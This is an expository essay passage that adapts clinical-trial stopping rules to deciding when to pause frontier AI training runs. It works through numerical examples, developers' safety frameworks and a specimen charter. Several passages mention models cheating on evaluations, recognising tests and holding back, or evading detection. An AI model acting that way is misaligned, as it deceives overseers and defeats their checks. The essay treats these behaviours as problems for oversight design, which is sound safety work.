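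O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 method sets the steepest boundary that avoids this problem. The z-value required at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k), which works out to a lead of 46 deaths at every look. A drug that falls short at one look therefore cannot succeed at a later one after losing ground. Once the drug leads by 46, it has about an even chance of finishing with at least that lead even if it has no effect on the remaining deaths.

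### Why O'Brien–Fleming is strict early

At the first look, the drug group must have 46 fewer deaths than the placebo group out of 100 in total, a split of 27 to 73. Few real treatments work that well. Proschan and colleagues defend strict early boundaries because the results are still highly variable and clinicians may still be learning to follow the protocol.

The strictness has little effect by the end. The final threshold is 2.04 instead of 1.96, and the trial needs few extra patients. In the University of Washington course's example, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a given effect needs 165 patients per arm with no interim looks. With four equally spaced looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary and 195 under a Pocock type.

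The main drawback is that patients stay on the worse treatment while the evidence builds up. In the same example, if the drug works as well as its designers hoped, the trial has about one chance in 300 of stopping at the first look, a 25% chance at the second and a 43% chance at the third. Pocock's boundary would often stop the trial sooner. In a trial that has an 85% chance of detecting the effect without an interim look, adding one look at the halfway point gives an effective drug a 48% chance of crossing Pocock's boundary at that look, but only a 25% chance of crossing O'Brien and Fleming's.

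### The invented trial under each rule

Suppose the drug helps, but less than its first results suggest:

| Look | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | z | Rule that first stops the trial or declares success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 2.00 | Uncorrected (1.96) |
| 2 | 118 | 82 | 2.55 | Pocock |
| 3 | 174 | 126 | 2.77 | O'Brien–Fleming |
| 4 | 227 | 173 | 2.70 | None |
| 5 | 278 | 222 | 2.50 | Haybittle–Peto |

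With no correction, the DMC would stop at the first look, where z is 2.00 and the boundary is 1.96. Under Pocock's rule, with a boundary of 2.41, it would stop at the second look, where z is 2.55. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, it would continue past the second look, where the boundary is 3.23, and stop at the third, where z is 2.77 and the boundary is 2.63. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, z never reaches the interim boundary of 3, so the trial would run to the end and succeed because the final z exceeds 1.96.

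All four rules lead to the conclusion that the drug works, but they give different estimates of how well. At the first look the drug arm has a third fewer deaths than the placebo arm, at the second 31% fewer, at the third 28% and at the end 20%. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate the effect, because a result is more likely to cross the boundary when chance has inflated it. The University of Washington course compares this to making two estimates and reporting the first alone if it is very large, but averaging the two if it is not. The average of all such reports would be too high.

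The rules also differ in how many patients go without an effective drug. Between the second and third looks, another 56 patients die on placebo and another 44 on the drug. Under Pocock's rule, the patients on placebo could switch to the drug before the third look. Whether the extra certainty is worth the wait depends partly on how much evidence doctors would need before prescribing the drug.

### Spending alpha over time

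The original Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming methods need a fixed number of looks at equal intervals. In practice a DMC usually meets on dates agreed months earlier, and deaths may not occur at an even rate between meetings. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method, in which the designers choose a function that sets how much of the type I error the trial may use by each information fraction. The statistician then uses this function to calculate the boundary at each meeting, so the boundaries don't have to be fixed in advance. The function starts at zero and reaches the full alpha at the end of the trial.

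A two-sided alpha of 5% allows 2.5% for wrongly declaring benefit and 2.5% for wrongly declaring harm. For each side, the most widely used function is

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

where t is the information fraction and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The function produces boundaries close to O'Brien and Fleming's. For the five looks of the invented trial they are 4.88, 3.36, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, so the trial would again stop at the third look.

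The University of Washington course illustrates the method with a trial that will end after 200 deaths. The first look takes place after 58 deaths, so t is 0.29. The function allows a type I error of 0.003% by then, which gives a boundary of 4.00. If z is below 4.00, the trial continues.

The second look takes place after 110 deaths, when t is 0.55. The function now allows a total of 0.25%, including what the trial used at the first look. The statistician sets the second boundary at 2.81, which gives a useless drug a 0.25% chance of crossing at least one of the two boundaries, taking account of the correlation between the looks. At 200 deaths the total is 2.5% and the boundary is 1.97.

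These calculations don't use the dates or number of future looks, so the DMC can meet after 58 deaths or 70, or add a meeting, and the total error rate is still 2.5%. This holds only if the timing does not depend on the results. If a committee called an extra meeting because z had just missed the boundary, the error rate could rise above the planned level. The course therefore still recommends stating the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

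The method also needs a reasonable estimate of the final number of events. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats, the planners expected 425 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests. By April 1989 there had been 48, and the committee expected only about 300 by the end. The lower estimate raised the information fraction from 0.11 to 0.16.

Designers can also choose a function that spends alpha faster, such as the Pocock type. Its formula for each side is α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t], where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718.

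The HIV trial of ddI and ddC shows how much the choice of boundary matters. The early gap between the drugs, which later disappeared, gave a z-statistic of about 2.6 at an information fraction of 0.24. If this had been the first look, the trial would have crossed a Pocock-type boundary, at about 2.4, but not an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary, at about 4.4.

### Stopping for futility

A drug that is doing badly may not be harming anyone, but continuing to test it exposes patients to risk and uses money that could pay for a trial of something better. A common way to judge whether such a trial is worth finishing is conditional power, the probability that the final result will cross the boundary, given the results so far and an assumption about the rest of the trial.

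Suppose the invented trial has 150 deaths in each arm at the third look. The drug arm would need to finish with at least 46 fewer deaths than the other arm, so the remaining 200 deaths would have to split at least 123 to 77 in the drug's favour. The designers had hoped the drug would cut the death rate by a quarter, which would produce a split of about 114 to 86. Even if the drug worked that well, the chance of reaching 123 would be about 12%.

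The general formula is

conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − c)/√(1 − t)]

where c is the final boundary and θ is the z-statistic that the designers expect at the end if their assumption is right. The numerator adds the progress so far to the progress expected from the remaining data and subtracts the target. Here z is 0, t is 0.6, θ is 3.22 and c is 2.04. If the drug has no effect, θ is 0 and the conditional power falls below 0.1%.

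A committee commonly considers stopping when conditional power, usually calculated with the effect the designers originally hoped for, falls below 10% or 20%. Lan, Simon and Halperin developed this approach, called stochastic curtailment, in 1982. It can also be used to stop for success. SAS's *The SEQTEST Procedure* describes doing so when the chance of a positive final result exceeds 80% or 90%, even assuming the drug has no effect.

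Stopping for futility sometimes ends a trial that would have succeeded, but the loss is small because a trial with 12% conditional power would probably have failed anyway. Suppose a trial has a 10% chance of missing a real effect and stops whenever conditional power is 20% or lower. According to the University of Washington course, its chance of missing the effect rises to at most 12.5%, even if the statistician checks continuously. The rule rarely applies before about a quarter of the data have arrived, because the remaining data can usually still reverse a poor result.

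Conditional power is only as reliable as the interim data used to calculate it. The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 stopped with a conditional power of about 10%, but its final analysis showed a significant benefit on the main endpoint. The interim analysis used investigators' judgements of whether tumours had grown, while the final analysis used central reviewers' judgements and included later follow-up.

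Futility boundaries can be binding or non-binding. A trial that stops for futility can no longer produce a type I error, so adding a futility boundary reduces the error rate below 5%. With a binding boundary, the designers offset this reduction by slightly lowering the threshold for success, so the trial needs slightly fewer patients. The DMC must then stop the trial whenever a result falls below the futility boundary, or the type I error rate may exceed 5%.

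With a non-binding boundary, the designers leave the success boundary unchanged, so the DMC can continue the trial, for example to collect more safety data, without raising the error above 5%. *Efficient use of interims* (Rufibach 2023) recommends against binding boundaries because they save little and force the committee to stop. The University of Washington course gives the same advice because a committee may well decide to ignore the boundary.

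Some trials should not stop for futility. When doctors already prescribe a treatment widely, it may take a large, complete trial to persuade them that it does not work. The investigators who tested testosterone in older men had no futility plan for that reason, and because they wanted full information on the risks to the heart and prostate. A trial can also become futile for reasons unrelated to the drug, for example when too few patients enrol or too few have the event the trial is counting.

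### Requiring less evidence for harm

The boundaries described so far are symmetrical, with the same z-value for benefit and harm. Many committees do not monitor this way because, as DeMets and colleagues explain, investigators want to be very sure before they claim that a drug works but usually have no interest in proving harm to the same standard. A sponsor can abandon a drug because of a worrying trend, but doctors need solid proof before they prescribe one.

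Proschan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of a drug for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The designers expect 24% of patients to die within 28 days on the standard treatment and 18% on the new drug. The trial enrols about 2,000 patients, and the DMC looks at the results after every 400. Suppose that 20% of the control patients have died at the first look. An O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would stop the trial for benefit only if 4.1% or fewer had died on the drug. If the harm boundary were its mirror image, the trial would continue until more than 42.6% had died on the drug. Proschan and colleagues doubt that many committees could accept such a harm boundary.

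A Pocock-type boundary is more suitable for harm at that point. With an alpha of 2.5% for harm, the trial would stop if about 31% of patients on the drug had died, and with 5%, it would stop at about 29%. But a Pocock-type boundary stays high late in the trial, when a committee would probably want to stop at a z-statistic of 2. Proschan and colleagues suggest a compromise that spends alpha as 0.05 × t^1.5. Its boundaries for harm at five looks are 2.61, 2.33, 2.14, 1.99 and 1.85.

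If the invented trial's results were reversed, 60 patients would have died on the drug and 40 on placebo by the first look, 118 and 82 by the second, and 174 and 126 by the third. The mirror image of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary would stop the trial at the third look. The compromise boundary would stop it at the second, because the z-statistic of 2.55 exceeds the threshold of 2.33. Between those looks, another 56 patients would die on the drug and 44 on placebo.

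The drawback is that the chance of wrongly abandoning a drug that does no harm rises from 2.5% to 5%. The committee accepted this in the second part of CAST, using a significance level of 5% for harm and 2.5% for benefit, after two of the drugs in the first part had proved dangerous.

The VIGOR board could have used such a boundary for heart problems. The excess of deaths and serious heart problems on rofecoxib by November 1999 gives a z-statistic of about 3.5, well above every value of the compromise boundary. It also exceeds the O'Brien–Fleming value of 3.23 for the second of five looks, but not the value of 4.56 for the first.

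A boundary can also be based on the wrong question. Proschan and colleagues describe a drug already known to cause blood clots. After three months, five patients on the drug and none in the control arm have had strokes. The probability of a split that uneven by chance is 0.06, and they have seen committees reassured because this is not below 0.05. But testing whether the drug causes clots is pointless when that is already known. The committee needs to estimate how often strokes occur and decide whether the benefit justifies them.

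For a known side effect, the designers can instead set the largest increase they would tolerate. If they would accept 15 percentage points more serious bleeding from a drug that restores blood flow to the heart, they set the boundary to test whether the true increase exceeds 15 points. The acceptable increase depends on the drug's benefit. A drug that saves lives can justify more bleeding than one that helps patients walk further, and a drug for healthy people can justify very little.

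Proschan and colleagues once advised some trials not to set a boundary for harm. They changed their minds because a boundary helps a DMC judge unfavorable results. But they found no ideal shape for it, and they warn sponsors that the DMC may recommend stopping before the data cross the boundary they choose.

For unexpected harms, some committees use ordinary p-values, and others pick a low threshold such as 0.01 because they are checking many side effects. A single death from liver failure may be enough to stop a trial if the clinicians on the committee think the drug caused it.

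## Setting stopping boundaries for a training run

The boundaries in the invented heart trial work because statisticians know what results to expect from a useless drug and how the result at one look relates to the result at the next. They know neither for a training run. A monitoring committee could still fix a boundary in advance, but would have to derive it another way.

### Assumptions that fail

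A trial's z-statistic compares two arms that differ only in the treatment. A training run produces one model, so the committee has to compare its score with a chosen threshold. Some developers describe a comparison in words. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle of three tiers for biological and chemical risk begins where a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That baseline is a kind of control arm, but testing against it would require researchers to randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare how far each group got. Anthropic has run trials with novices on one of its models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A developer could hardly repeat such a trial at every checkpoint.

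Each checkpoint is also a different model with new parameters, so its test results replace the earlier ones, whereas each look at the heart trial adds data to the earlier looks. The information fraction therefore has no meaning here. If testers use the same 200 tasks each time, the first checkpoint's score is about as precise as the final checkpoint's.

Finally, the score rises because developers train models to be more capable. If training goes on long enough, the model will probably cross any line the committee draws, and the main uncertainty is when. The counterpart of a type I error is therefore stopping before the model reaches the line, and the counterpart of a type II error is stopping after.

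### Choosing the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is the assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it. In most trials, it is that the drug has no effect. The direct equivalent for a training run is that training has not changed the model's dangerous abilities, which is false from the start. If a model solves 8 of 200 dangerous tasks at one checkpoint and 52 at a later one, comparing the two gives a z-statistic of about 6. A result that large would stop a trial, but here it only confirms that the training is working.

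The committee has two more useful choices. It can assume that the model is below the line until tests show otherwise, which requires proof of danger, or that the model has reached the line until tests rule that out, which requires proof of safety. Some trials already work the second way. A company that wants to show its drug is no worse than an existing one must rule out that it is worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

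OpenAI leans towards requiring proof of safety. It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, and it regards the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no particular result obliges it to act.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests each of five checkpoints on 200 tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, sampled from the many that an attacker might attempt. Before training, the developer and the committee agree that the model must not be able to solve 20% or more of all such tasks. At the five checkpoints, the model solves 8, 16, 26, 38 and 52 of the 200 tasks.

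A model exactly at the 20% line would solve 40 of the 200 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 5.66. The z-statistic is (number solved − 40) / 5.66. The 97.5% upper limit is the highest true success rate that the result does not rule out. For 26 solved tasks, or 13%, the limit is 18.4%, the value of p that satisfies p − 0.13 = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200).

| Checkpoint | Solved | z | O'Brien–Fleming boundary (tasks needed) | 97.5% upper limit | If danger must be proved | If safety must be proved |
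|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (4%) | −5.66 | 4.56 (66) | 7.7% | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 16 (8%) | −4.24 | 3.23 (59) | 12.6% | Continue | Continue |
| 3 | 26 (13%) | −2.47 | 2.63 (55) | 18.4% | Continue | Continue |
| 4 | 38 (19%) | −0.35 | 2.28 (53) | 25.0% | Continue | **Stop** |
| 5 | 52 (26%) | 2.12 | 2.04 (52) | 32.5% | **Stop** | |

If danger must be proved, the run stops at the fifth checkpoint, where z narrowly crosses the boundary. With 51 tasks solved, z would have been 1.94 and the run would have continued. Pocock's boundary of 2.41 would not have stopped the run at any checkpoint. If safety must be proved, the run stops at the fourth checkpoint, because the upper limit has risen above 20%.

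Between the two rules lies a wide range of scores that prove nothing. With 200 tasks, a score of 28 or lower proves safety and a score of 52 or higher proves danger. More tasks narrow the range:

| Number of tasks | Highest score that proves safety | Lowest score that proves danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 32% |
| 200 | 14% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 22.6% |

The choice of null hypothesis therefore affects how well the developer will test. A developer who wants to continue training benefits from a small, weak test if danger must be proved, but from a large one if safety must be proved. With 200 tasks, the developer would fail about 30% of the time to prove the safety of a model whose true success rate is a harmless 13%. With 1,000 tasks, the developer would almost never fail.

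### Why the O'Brien–Fleming values do not carry over

O'Brien and Fleming's values depend on knowing the correlation between looks, which isn't known here. If testers drew new tasks each time and the model stayed at 20%, the five results would be independent, and the chance that at least one crossed its boundary would be about 3.6%, instead of the 2.5% that the method is designed to allow on each side. If testers reused the same tasks, the results would be correlated, but by an amount nobody knows in advance.

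The 3.6% is itself unrealistic, since no model has a true rate of exactly 20% for the whole run. At the early checkpoints the true rate is far below 20%, and a false alarm is almost impossible. A model with a true rate of 19% would reach even the uncorrected critical value of 1.96 less than 1% of the time. Repeated looks therefore do little harm here, unlike in clinical trials.

Extra looks do even less harm if the developer must prove safety for the run to continue. The serious error is then to let a run continue past a checkpoint that has reached the line. This can happen only if the model passes the test at the first such checkpoint, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%, however many looks came before. Extra looks therefore need no correction, provided that the developer gets only one attempt at each checkpoint. If it could retest a checkpoint until the model happened to score low enough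 to pass, the error rate would grow just as it does in a trial.

### False alarms and missed alarms

When a trial stops for benefit, the patients on placebo usually switch to the drug, and nobody can restart the comparison. A training run can resume from a saved checkpoint, so a false alarm delays the developer, leaves some computers idle and perhaps lets competitors gain ground. The harm from a missed alarm may be irreversible, for example if thieves copy the model or the model gets into other companies' computers.

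If a needless pause causes a loss D and a missed danger causes a loss M, stopping is better on average whenever the probability of danger exceeds D/(D + M). The committee should therefore stop at a probability of about 1% if M is 100 times D, or about 9% if M is ten times D. Nobody can measure M well, but the calculation shows why requiring 97.5% confidence of danger is hard to defend.

For the same reason, O'Brien and Fleming's strict early boundary seems wrong for a training run. They require stronger evidence to stop a trial early because early results come from few patients, but here the model attempts all 200 tasks at the first checkpoint. Their boundary would let the run continue even if the model solved 65 tasks, or 32.5%, at that checkpoint. A score that far over the threshold is more alarming then than at the end, because most of the training is still to come. The developer has also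 spent the least at that point.

The case for requiring stronger evidence to stop early in a run is that early tests may be less reliable. Testers are still adapting their tools to the new model, and a mistake in a test, such as leaving answers where the model can find them, can look like a leap in ability. If the committee can only advise, the developer may also start ignoring its warnings after several false alarms.

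Those are good reasons to check an early alarm but not to raise the boundary. Testers can rerun a suspicious evaluation while training is paused, in far less time than it takes to enrol more patients. DMCs already use less strict early boundaries when they monitor for harm, as with the compromise boundary in the sepsis example. For a training run, the boundary should be at least as easy to cross at the first checkpoint as at the last.

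### Detecting a change of pace

Factories have long faced a similar problem, because they need to catch a machine that drifts out of adjustment quickly, without stopping the line for every odd part. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to do this. It adds up small departures from an expected value until the total is too large to put down to chance.

Suppose that before training, the developer in the example predicted the model would solve 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 tasks at successive checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the committee subtracts the predicted number from the number solved, subtracts another 3 to allow for chance, and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The committee investigates when the total reaches 10.

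| Checkpoint | Forecast | Solved | Excess | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 26 | 38 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 52 | 20 | 29 |

The alarm comes at the fourth checkpoint, while the score is still 19%. Statisticians judge a CUSUM by how long it takes to detect a real change and how long it usually runs between false alarms. These measures suit a quantity that is certain to rise. A lower alarm level shortens both times.

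Because a CUSUM detects departures from a forecast, it would raise no alarm if the model became dangerous as its developer had forecast. It can therefore only supplement a fixed line, but it can show that the model is improving in a way its developer did not expect.

### Testing without a fixed number of tasks

The 97.5% upper limit is valid only if testers decide the number of tasks beforehand. If they keep adding tasks until a disappointing result improves, the limit will be too low more than 2.5% of the time. With anytime-valid methods, the limit stays valid even if testers check the results after every task and stop whenever they like.

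One such method uses an e-value, a running score of the evidence against the null hypothesis. To test whether a checkpoint's success rate is below the 20% line, the committee can compare 20% with a safer rate, say 10%. The score starts at 1. Each solved task halves it, because a solution is half as likely at 10% as at 20%. Each failure multiplies it by 1.125, which is 0.9/0.8. If the true rate is 20% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however long the test lasts. This guarantee goes back to a 1939 result by Jean Ville.

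In the example, if the solved tasks are spread evenly, testers can prove the first checkpoint safe after about 44 tasks and the second after about 70, then stop and save most of their work. The third checkpoint's score reaches only about 12 after 200 tasks, so its safety remains unproved, even though its ordinary upper limit was 18.4%. This standard is stricter than the ordinary one, but it lets the committee ask for another 100 tasks without raising the error rate. If the model keeps solving 13% of them, the score will reach 40 after about 300 tasks in total.

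A confidence sequence applies the same idea to a range. After each task, it gives the range of success rates that the evidence has not yet ruled out. The true rate has a stated probability of lying inside all of these ranges at once.

Both methods suit testing a single checkpoint, but pooling results across checkpoints requires an assumption about how the model changes between them. Both methods also need tasks drawn in random order from a larger set. If 100 of the tasks are small variations on one problem, the evidence will look much stronger than it is.

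### Leaving room for growth

A score is out of date once training resumes, so a stopping boundary should include a margin for what the model may learn before the next check.

At the third checkpoint of the example, the score has risen by 8 tasks and then by 10, to 26. If it next rises by 12, the model will solve 38 tasks at the fourth checkpoint, ten more than the highest score that proves safety. At that rate it would reach the highest safe score, 28, after about a sixth of the usual interval. A committee that took account of the forecast would therefore recommend a pause or a much earlier next check at the third checkpoint, one checkpoint before the upper limit crosses the line.

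*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that developers do much of this work before the final training run. They would pair a measurable risk threshold, such as a score on a set of tasks, with a measurable standard for the safeguards that level of risk requires. To predict which safeguards they will need, they would use scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, training and performance. If the model reached the risk threshold and the safeguards fell short, they would pause development.

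Their method also ties a line such as 20% to a level of risk. Society, or in practice the developer, first sets a tolerable risk, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then estimate which tasks a model would have to solve to raise the risk by a given amount. The estimates would be rough, but they would at least connect the test to a harm.

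Forecasts fail when the pace of improvement changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict text. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin based on the earlier trend would have been about seven times too small.

Tests on small models can mislead too. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves that if a total is the sum of several quantities growing at different power-law rates, a single power law fitted to small models will always underestimate the total for larger ones, because the fastest-growing quantity contributes little at small scale but dominates later. The proof does not show that dangerous abilities grow this way, but it is a reason to set a larger margin than a straight extrapolation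 suggests.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers' published safety frameworks are the closest existing equivalent to stopping boundaries. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic, one of the eight, loosened its commitment two months later.

Most of the thresholds are qualitative. Microsoft's "high" level for weapons includes meaningful help to a person with a scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. Anthropic's older policy described a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is young. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely more on benchmark scores. A committee could apply a benchmark score directly, but with a qualitative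 threshold it would have to debate what "meaningful" means when the developer most wanted a particular answer.

OpenAI's framework sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new capability tier. The company then weighs expert testing and other evidence before deciding whether it has. The fixed scores resemble a stopping boundary and the weighing resembles a DMC's judgement, except that OpenAI does both itself. The evaluations the framework describes take place before deployment, possibly long after the model gains the ability.

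Its tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, are harder to use as stopping boundaries. A model reaches the middle tier when it can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation, so it could score below the threshold on the test for that ability. Any usable boundary must therefore come earlier, at abilities that testers can still observe. For example, one sign in the lowest tier is that a model subtly underperforms when instructed to. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

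The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for an association of AI developers, argues that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk itself but may miss how people will use a model after release. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), most of the experts surveyed agreed that a company that breaches a threshold should disclose this publicly and inform the people most concerned, but they did not agree on what else it should do. A clinical trial protocol would be incomplete if it set a stopping boundary without specifying what happens when the boundary is crossed.

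### Measuring the pace of AI research

Some thresholds concern the speed of AI research, since a model that greatly accelerates it could produce more dangerous successors before anyone can respond. Anthropic's threshold is a "sustained 2x" acceleration, meaning that the pace of research doubles and stays at that level.

A committee would need to know the normal pace, and nobody knows it precisely. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If these figures are doubling times, the pace of research could double, from one doubling every 9 months to one every 4.5, and still be within the interval. Requiring the speedup to be "sustained" adds further delay, because the committee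 must wait several months to be sure that it has lasted.

The post mainly criticizes OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, which involves a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI expresses it in terms of a "generational improvement" between models, but doesn't define a generation or give an exact number of months. The post concludes that the threshold is "hardly falsifiable". Anthropic's threshold is at least a number, but its baseline is also unclear. Both describe a past trend, so a committee could use them to confirm that research had accelerated, but hardly to stop a run in time.

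Time horizons can be less precise than they look. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if those attempts count as failures than if they count as successes.

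Suppose a charter set the boundary at 40 hours, about a working week. An estimate of 11 hours would put the model well below the boundary, while 270 hours would be almost seven times the boundary. Correcting for repeated looks would not resolve this uncertainty, because it comes from a scoring decision rather than chance. Adding tasks would only make both estimates more precise.

How testers should score cheating depends on the danger they are testing for. If they want to know whether a model can do a week of honest engineering, they should count cheating as failure. If the fear is that a model will get its way by any available means, a clever exploit of the test is evidence that it can. A charter should settle the scoring in advance and treat the boundary as crossed if the model crosses it under either method. A model that recognises a test and holds back would score lower under both.

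### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a boundary based on perplexity, which can be measured without dangerous tasks. Perplexity, explained in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text that was not in its training data. A model that has narrowed the next fragment down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, and researchers usually report the logarithm.

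On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. The proposal includes both a boundary and a condition for restarting, which most safety frameworks lack.

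The measure applies during pretraining, when tests of dangerous abilities are least reliable, and it changes smoothly, so developers can forecast when a run will reach the limit. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
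- Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, dangerous or otherwise.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that greatly increased what models could do.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller gains may bring larger leaps in ability.

The third weakness would already have mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress between the two models came from post-training, and a perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

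Comparing models between companies may be easier than it looks. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, reported in Japanese that Microsoft had tested one of its own base models on OpenAI's dataset and that it scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But differences in how models split text into fragments can also shift the score. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration is partly a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts, though he notes that the test set is small. Cotra supports the publication and calls perplexity a natural basis for limits.

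Perplexity would work best as a trigger for convening the committee, with the decision to continue the run based on tests of dangerous abilities. It would be arbitrary as the only boundary because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 therefore reflects caution rather than evidence of danger at that point.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests other measures. One is an index that combines many benchmarks, ideally including some private ones that developers cannot train for. Another is a minimum age for any model that a company uses in its AI research, perhaps nine months after training ends. A minimum age is easy to check and requires no evaluation, but it restricts how a company uses a finished model and would not stop a training run.

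### Two small runs with rules fixed in advance

*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (Tran and Dang, 2026) describes a training run that a program could halt without human approval. Tran and Dang were testing their own training software by reproducing a published run of a small, 124-million-parameter language model. As an approximate control arm, they first trained the same model with established software on the same machine and recorded its loss, a measure of prediction error.

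Every few minutes the program compared the two runs. It would stop the new one if its loss was more than 5% above the reference at three consecutive evaluations, since a single evaluation is noisy. The reference run had covered only the first 2,000 of 18,865 steps, so Tran and Dang estimated the rest of its loss curve. They let the program use the estimated part to issue warnings but not to stop the run, because a wrong estimate could needlessly end a run and lose several days' work. Beyond step 2,000, the program could still stop a run whose loss had not improved for a set number of evaluations.

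The program did not stop the run, which finished with a loss of 3.26, against 3.29 in the published run. In a later stage, which adapted another small model to medical questions, the program issued 146 verdicts and no alarms. However, the model was evaluated only 14 times, and 12 of the verdicts came before the first evaluation. The rule produced no false alarms, but neither run went wrong, so they did not test whether it would catch a fault.

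The data also contain the best evidence for a looser limit early in training. The new model and a second reference run were both healthy, but their losses differed by 2.6% at step 750 and by only 0.8% at step 6,250. The 5% limit was about twice the ordinary difference early on and six times as large later. A limit that started loose and tightened would suit this comparison better. This reasoning applies to comparing loss with a reference curve, not to a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities.

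Tran and Dang let only boundaries based on measurements stop a run, which made sense because their model could harm nobody. For a frontier model, a missed alarm may do far more harm than a pause, so a boundary based on a forecast should be able to stop the run too.

Canale's study shows what it takes to keep to a rule when the results are awkward. Canale tested whether the effort needed to correct a model's faults grows faster than the model, by training small corrective add-ons for open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and counting the examples needed to reduce each fault to a target level. The registered rule classified faults by an exponent, where 1 means that computing effort grows in proportion to model size. Growth was judged to help if the whole confidence interval was below 0.9, to make things worse if it was above 1.1, and to make no difference to the relative effort if it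 lay between the two. Any other result was "undetermined".

For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the exponent was 0.89 with an interval from 0.52 to 1.27, so the result was undetermined. It depended heavily on a single erratic run at the largest size. Canale then added two more runs at that size, which moved the exponent to 0.83 and the interval to between 0.52 and 1.15, but the result was still undetermined.

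Adding runs because a result looks odd can distort the error rate, just as it can when a DMC calls an extra meeting after a near miss. Canale kept the registered analysis as the official result, reported the new one beside it and logged the addition as a deviation. The log also records a higher budget limit and one run repeated for technical reasons. A committee monitoring a training run will have to change its plans too, and a public log would let others judge whether the changes favoured the developer.

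An undetermined result had no consequences in Canale's study, but in a training run someone must decide how to respond to one. If safety must be proved before training continues, the run pauses.

### A specimen boundary

The specimen charter left its boundaries to Annex A. An entry for one dangerous ability might read as follows, again with illustrative numbers.

**Annex A, entry 1: breaking into computer networks**

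1. Line. The model must not be able to solve 20% of the tasks in a private pool. The annex records the experts' reasons for choosing 20%.
2. Test. The evaluation group draws tasks from the pool at random and gives the model at least the tools, attempts and time listed here.
3. Rule. Training continues only if the e-value against a 20% success rate reaches 40 within 600 tasks. Any other result crosses the boundary.
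4. Margin. Training also pauses if the group's forecast for the next check is above the highest score that would prove safety.
5. Cheating. The group scores cheating both as success and as failure, and the higher score counts.
6. Faulty tests. The group may repeat a test once if it finds a fault, and must describe the fault in writing before it sees the new result. Training waits in the meantime.
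7. Changes. The committee may tighten this entry during the run. It logs every change and departure from the plan, with the date and the results it had seen by then.

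## Timing the checks during training

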